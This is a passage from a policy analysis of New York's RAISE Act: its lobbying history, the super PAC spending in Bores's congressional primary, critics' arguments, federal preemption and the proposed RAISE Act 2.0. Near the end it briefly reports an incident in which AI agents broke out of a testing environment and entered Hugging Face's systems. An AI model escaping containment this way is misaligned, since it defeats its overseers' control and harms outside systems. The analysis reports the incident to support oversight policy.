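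According to Lapowsky's sources, the draft also went further than Tech:NYC had asked. In talks with legislators, the group had preferred some of the June bill's language to SB 53's, but Hochul's draft kept none of it. This is compatible with Dayen's report that Tech:NYC wanted a bill more like California's, since the group could have wanted a more similar bill without wanting an identical one. The sources' account makes it unlikely that Tech:NYC dictated the draft, but it does not rule out the influence of other companies or investors.

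Industry pressure also influenced New York's law through SB 53. California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, had cut fines and removed outside audits after technology companies objected. Even if Hochul copied SB 53 purely for consistency, she adopted concessions that companies had won in California. Lobbying probably contributed to her decision to reopen the June bill, while SB 53 largely determined what replaced it. Because the talks were private, there is no good way to tell whether she would have made the same choice without the campaign.

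### The fight over Bores's seat

In October 2025 Bores announced he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, a wealthy and heavily Democratic part of Manhattan where the incumbent, Jerrold Nadler, was retiring. Leading the Future spent heavily against him through an affiliate, Think Big. Its first ad claimed that his law would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. Newsday (2026) reported that the group had accepted the amended act by June but still called his views extreme.

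Other groups then spent more than twice as much to help him. The largest was Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network called Public First. Former congressman Brad Carson runs the network to support AI regulation. He said Public First had raised $30 million from nonprofit organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million more. Larsen said he was responding to threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation.

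| Committee | Position on Bores | Spending on the race | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against | $8.16 million | Leading the Future; Conway gave $500,000 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $15.03 million | Public First groups |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million by early June | Larsen |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58 million by early June | Chiefly Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee |

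The first two totals come from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), which track election filings up to 1 December. The others come from Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* and *Dream NYC* (2026), and don't cover the final weeks of the campaign.

Published spending totals differ mainly because reporters counted at different times and included different groups. In early June, filings showed $5.50 million for Bores and $4.17 million against him. Newsday later counted $7.6 million against him and, before Larsen's pledge, more than $10 million for him from groups with some Anthropic funding. After the vote, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the support at roughly $13 million, counting only Public First.

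In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan congressional race*, Rogelberg (2026) put spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported almost the same figures in August. These figures fit the filings. Jobs and Democracy's $15.03 million, Dream NYC's $0.58 million and Larsen's full pledge add up to about $19.1 million, and adding the $8.16 million from Bores's opponents brings the total to about $27 million. The count leaves out a few smaller groups, such as Guardrails Alliance, for which Citation Needed (2026) lists ad purchases of $175,000 and $110,000 in mid-June.

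The sources of this money are more varied than headlines about a war between Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025, but Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz together gave as much, according to NOTUS. Anthropic employees had given Bores's campaign $186,000 by early June, but OpenAI employees had also given it $57,500.

On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Lasher led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The Information reported a final margin of about 5,000 votes.

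The result is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI policy, because Lasher agreed with Bores on much of it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and is listed second, after Bores, on the Assembly's June print. He also supported a pause in data centre construction, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Carson preferred Bores but said before the vote that his side would "win either way".

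Lasher had other advantages. Nadler and Hochul endorsed him, as did former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put $10 million toward supporting him. AI was also a low priority for most voters. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a national Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg.

It is unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had backed the June bill, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future targeted him and that the backlash made him a contender. But Calvin is an ally of Bores, and later ads supporting Bores could also explain his rise. The attacks may have had more effect on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the bill, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send politicians a signal. Legislators considering a similar bill now know that it could bring $8 million of attack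 ads, and perhaps more than that in spending in their support.

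## The arguments about innovation, vague wording and state rules

The slogan in the attack ads against Bores was a short version of a case that trade groups had made in 2025. The groups argued that the June bill would drive startups out of New York, that companies could not tell what it required, that computing power was a poor measure of danger, and that AI regulation should be left to Congress. Some also objected to clauses that the sponsors had already deleted.

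### Which version the critics attacked

Bores told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*) that he began sending drafts to all the major developers in August 2024 and revised the bill after several rounds of comments. The text therefore kept changing while its critics were writing about it.

In a letter to legislative leaders on 12 May 2025, which the R Street Institute published, nine signatories objected to the March version's annual audits and its fines based on a company's computing costs. The March text, as the New York State Senate printed it, set fines of up to 5% of those costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The sponsors later dropped the audits and set fixed maximum fines. The signatories also feared that developers might need approval before releasing a model, but no version of the bill required that.

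On 17 June CCIA (2025), which had signed the May letter, told Hochul that the bill would remove the legal protections developers use to manage the risk of misuse. This seems to refer to a clause that cancelled contract terms shifting liability to customers. The 3 June version still contained the clause, but the sponsors deleted it before the vote. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) repeated the complaint at the end of June.

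*New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense*, an op-ed from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, was less accurate. It came out after the vote but still described yearly outside reviews and fines of $5 million to $15 million. The fines look like the March percentages applied to a company that had spent $100 million. The op-ed also put the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people instead of 100.

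Two letters did address the final text, and they are the best guide to the case against the June bill. On 10 June the AI Alliance complained that a developer's responsibility would depend on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented a harmful use, a test the sponsors had added the day before. A week later Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, quoted the final wording.

### Startups and free models

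The simplest innovation argument was that startups could least afford the expense of safety duties and would therefore close or leave. The May coalition counted more than 2,000 AI startups in New York, 35 of them private companies worth over $1 billion.

The argument fails because the June bill's $100 million spending threshold excluded ordinary startups. The coalition cited startups working on drug discovery, teaching and city planning, but they would have had duties only if they also trained models on that scale. The American Innovators Network went further in a memo opposing three AI bills, which is described in City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. It warned that teachers, domestic violence services and even students could face legal trouble, but the RAISE Act would not have covered any of them.

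The objection is stronger for a young company that hopes to compete with OpenAI, since it would take on the duties as soon as it reached the frontier. But the coalition, the AI Alliance and Hedger did not estimate what compliance would cost. If it cost, for illustration, $2 million a year, that would be 2% of the lowest computing spending that the June bill covered.

Bores and Spence answered the innovation argument in their Buffalo News column by comparing the bill to building codes, which make buildings safe without stopping construction. That is a fair reply to the claim that any regulation kills an industry. Their comparison with asbestos and lead inspections fits less well, because those inspectors come from outside, and the sponsors had given up outside audits.

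The AI Alliance made a better argument, which applied even if startups had no duties under the act. It argued that if New York held developers of open models responsible for other people's misuse, those developers would forbid New York companies to use their models. The companies would then have to pay for something they could otherwise get free, or use an older model.

Suppose a ten-person company in Brooklyn downloads a free frontier model and spends $50,000 adapting it to summarise medical records. The June bill would have placed no duties on the company, but the model's developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and test whether someone could modify the model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. If a bad summary led to a patient's death, the bill would not have held the developer responsible, because one death is far below the threshold for critical harm.

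Banning use of the model in New York through its licence would have helped the developer little. The bill covered any model operating even partly in the state, so it might still have applied if someone ran a copy there in breach of the licence. The alliance did not name any developer that planned such a ban.

A developer might instead have decided not to publish a model's weights anywhere, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model and the developer cannot take it back. If the stripped model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it might well have been an unreasonable risk. The Brooklyn company would then have lost access to the newest free model, though it could still have used older or smaller ones. The bill's sponsors intended it to stop such releases, and the alliance's letter did not discuss whether a model that dangerous should be free to download.

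The rewrite removed most of this problem along with the release ban. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, Hochul also allowed developers of open models to describe the limits of what they know in an incident report if an outsider has modified the model.

### "Unreasonable risk" and other people's misuse

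Hedger called the bill's standards "perilously ambiguous". The bill required developers to adopt "reasonable protections", "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm and avoid "unreasonable risk", but defined none of these phrases.

Supporters replied that such words are common in many areas of law. The parents' letter that the Tech Oversight Project published referred to "a basic duty of care" like that in any other industry. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers all have to take reasonable care without a numerical standard. But courts have worked out what careful driving means from a great many road accidents, and they have had hardly any cases about frontier models. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model gives a novice some help with a dangerous virus, and that its filters block 99 of every 100 such requests. Nothing in the June bill would have settled whether releasing the model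 was reasonable. Reason Foundation was right that the legislature had supplied no examples, measurements or probabilities.

The op-ed was wrong, however, to say that the attorney general would decide what the phrase meant. The courts would have decided, which would have given companies a fair hearing but left them unsure what the law allowed until the first few cases had been ruled on.

In August 2025 the sponsors replied again, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code linked to the EU's AI Act. In a press statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), they said this proved it had always been "a lie" that the biggest developers could not follow such rules. The companies' decision is good evidence that they thought safety rules of this general kind were workable, but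 much weaker evidence of what a New York judge would call unreasonable. The sponsors also did not explain how the code treats open models, which were the AI Alliance's main concern.

The complaint about misuse is weaker than the complaint about vagueness, because opponents confused a duty to plan for a disaster with liability for every harm. Hedger wrote that nobody blames a carmaker when a driver speeds, or a software company when a criminal types a fraudulent letter on a word processor. The June bill did not cover that kind of fraud. Critical harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. The AI Alliance overlooked the same limit when it complained that developers would have to foresee an "indefinite range" of uses.

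Under the New York State Senate text, a critical harm was not in itself a violation. The attorney general could sue over failures such as a missing protocol, inadequate safeguards, a late report or an unreasonably risky release. A developer that had met its obligations would have owed no penalty if someone still managed to build a weapon, and it could argue in court that somebody else was responsible. Victims could still have sued under ordinary negligence law, as they could without the bill, and might have cited a breach of the act as evidence. This added some legal risk for companies but did not make them automatically liable.

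A City Journal editorial, which National Law Review summarised, argued that misuse comes from human intent and that market solutions such as content filters work better than a legal checklist. But the June bill did not prescribe a checklist of safeguards. A developer that relied on filters could have said so in its safety protocol, and would have had to show how it tested them.

### Computing power and revenue as measures

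The AI Alliance also called the bill's computing threshold arbitrary and a bad proxy for risk, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. The criticism is partly right, since a small model trained on virology data could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertising copy.

However, the threshold was meant to determine which companies had to examine their models for danger. Computing power suits that purpose because a developer knows the figure before releasing a model. The alliance's point also conflicts with its conclusion. If small, efficient models can be as risky as large ones, the June bill covered too few models, which is an argument for a wider law.

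The May coalition wanted the state to regulate specific misuses rather than the models themselves. That works reasonably well for fraud, where the police can act after the first complaints, but poorly for biological weapons. The coalition had a stronger argument when it asked why, if the models were dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities. The bill did not name the project, but it exempted academic research, and a university's model would be no safer than a company's. The exemption probably mattered little, since few universities could spend $100 million on training a model.

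The amended act's revenue test is no better as a measure of danger. Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford to comply, but it isn't directly related to what a model can do. A company may also release a dangerous model a year or more before its revenue is high enough for the main duties to apply.

### State rules and federal law

Hedger argued that AI crosses state lines and that a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" would be a nightmare for companies. Bores partly agreed, telling Tech Brew that 50 states with 50 different rules forever would be bad and that a federal law would be best for many AI issues. But he said Congress moves slowly, having passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774. He suggested that states could experiment and Congress could adopt what worked. He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard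 in five or ten years.

State laws can differ without contradicting each other. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days can obey both laws by reporting to both within 72 hours. This takes extra paperwork, which the largest AI companies can handle. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

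The coalition had also complained that the bill would regulate developers across the country, whatever their ties to New York. The complaint had some basis in May, because the March version contained no clause limiting the bill's geographic reach. The sponsors then restricted the bill to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This changed little in practice for a company that offers its model nationwide.

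NetChoice also raised a constitutional objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had compelled speech by making businesses give opinions on the possible harms of their websites. Hedger argued that requiring companies to describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm has the same flaw. The case is not binding in New York, which is in a different federal circuit, and much of a safety protocol is factual, such as how a company tests its models and protects their weights. But a developer must also publish its judgment about risk, so the objection is serious. It still applies after the rewrite, because large developers must still publish a safety framework.

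Federal action might make these questions moot. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*, the order directs:

- the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
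- the commerce secretary to publish a list of laws that the administration considers onerous;
- the commerce secretary to set conditions under which states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money;
- federal agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

The order did not cancel any state law. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress, and Congress had already rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

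In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, drafted a bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", which would probably include the RAISE Act. Supporters of state laws would find this easier to accept than a moratorium alone, because federal duties would replace the state ones. In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat had proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and that a senior Senate Democrat had set out a plan for catastrophic risks. These were all only proposals, and in early November supporters of state laws could still point to the lack of a federal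 policy.

SB 53 complicates the case for a New York law because it already binds the same companies. When California enacted it, the RAISE Act's sponsors said in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that it showed safeguards were "both necessary and possible". An opponent could reply that New York no longer needed its own. A second law causes less trouble if it closely matches the first, but it also adds less. The amended act adds a power for New York to sue, a shorter reporting deadline and an office that can write further rules. It would also remain in force if California weakened SB 53. The June bill would have added far more, above all the release ban, but it also differed more from California's law.

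### RAISE Act 2.0

On 29 October 2026 Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a stronger bill, according to PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026). RAISE Act 2.0 would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on developing such models over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026) and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describe its main provisions:

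- Developers would report every three months on their computing resources and on how much of their AI research AI itself carries out.
- They would tell the state within 72 hours if a model's risk or the automation of their research rose significantly.
- They would assess their risks every 90 days, and independent examiners with a state licence would check those assessments and the companies' safety practices.
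- The state's new AI office, known as DIGIT, could limit the computing that a developer uses for training and automated research if this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York.

Fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A first violation lasting a month could cost about $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under the amended act.

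The spending test is meant to cover rich companies that have not yet released a product, but it would cover only those at the very top of the industry. Three hypothetical developers, each of which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, illustrate this.

| Developer | June bill | Main duties of the amended act | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue; $300 million spent, all on computing for one model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
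| No revenue; $1.2 billion spent in three years, mostly on computing for frontier models | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| $600 million in yearly revenue; $80 million spent, all on computing for one model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Encode, which had backed the June bill, says events in 2026 justify the new bill. Its director of state policy, Ben Snyder, told StateScoop that models at every major frontier company had done things they were not supposed to do. In July, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Snyder said the outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information.

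The July incident is strong evidence that better reporting is needed. A similar escape that damaged only computers would not count as a reportable loss of control under the amended act, although the clause on deception might apply. The limits on the outside researchers also support Snyder's case for examiners with a legal right to inspect. Even when a company reports an incident, the public may not learn of it. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

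The case for limiting computing power is less direct. The July failure was a containment failure, and using less computing power would not necessarily have prevented it. Snyder argues that companies are developing AI faster than they can make it safe, especially as AI takes over more of the research. That is a reason to want a way to slow them down, but it is not enough to determine when DIGIT should step in or how low it should set the limit.

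Some of the 2025 objections apply more strongly to this bill than to the June bill. Reason Foundation's complaint about executive discretion would apply to an office that could decide how much computing a company may use. The complaint about out-of-state reach would also apply, because a New York limit could restrict training in a data centre in Texas. The argument about startups is even weaker because of the $1 billion threshold.

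Business groups are likely to resist the examiners. Three days before the bill appeared, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published testimony on separate AI bills before the New York City Council. Tomkowitz (2026) objected to a proposed rule requiring outside validation before a company could sell or deploy an AI system, saying this could work as a system of prior approval. The Chamber preferred risk assessments and documentation. But it also wanted lawmakers to focus on clearly defined high-risk uses rather than routine business software, and RAISE Act 2.0 would apply only to frontier developers. Tomkowitz also cited the RAISE Act as a reason for the council to consider whether it needed its own bills.

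Hochul has given some sign that she might accept stricter rules. In September she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She said this five weeks before RAISE Act 2.0 appeared, so she was not endorsing the bill. On 2 November the bill was before the Senate Rules Committee. It belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January unless both houses pass it by the end of the year.
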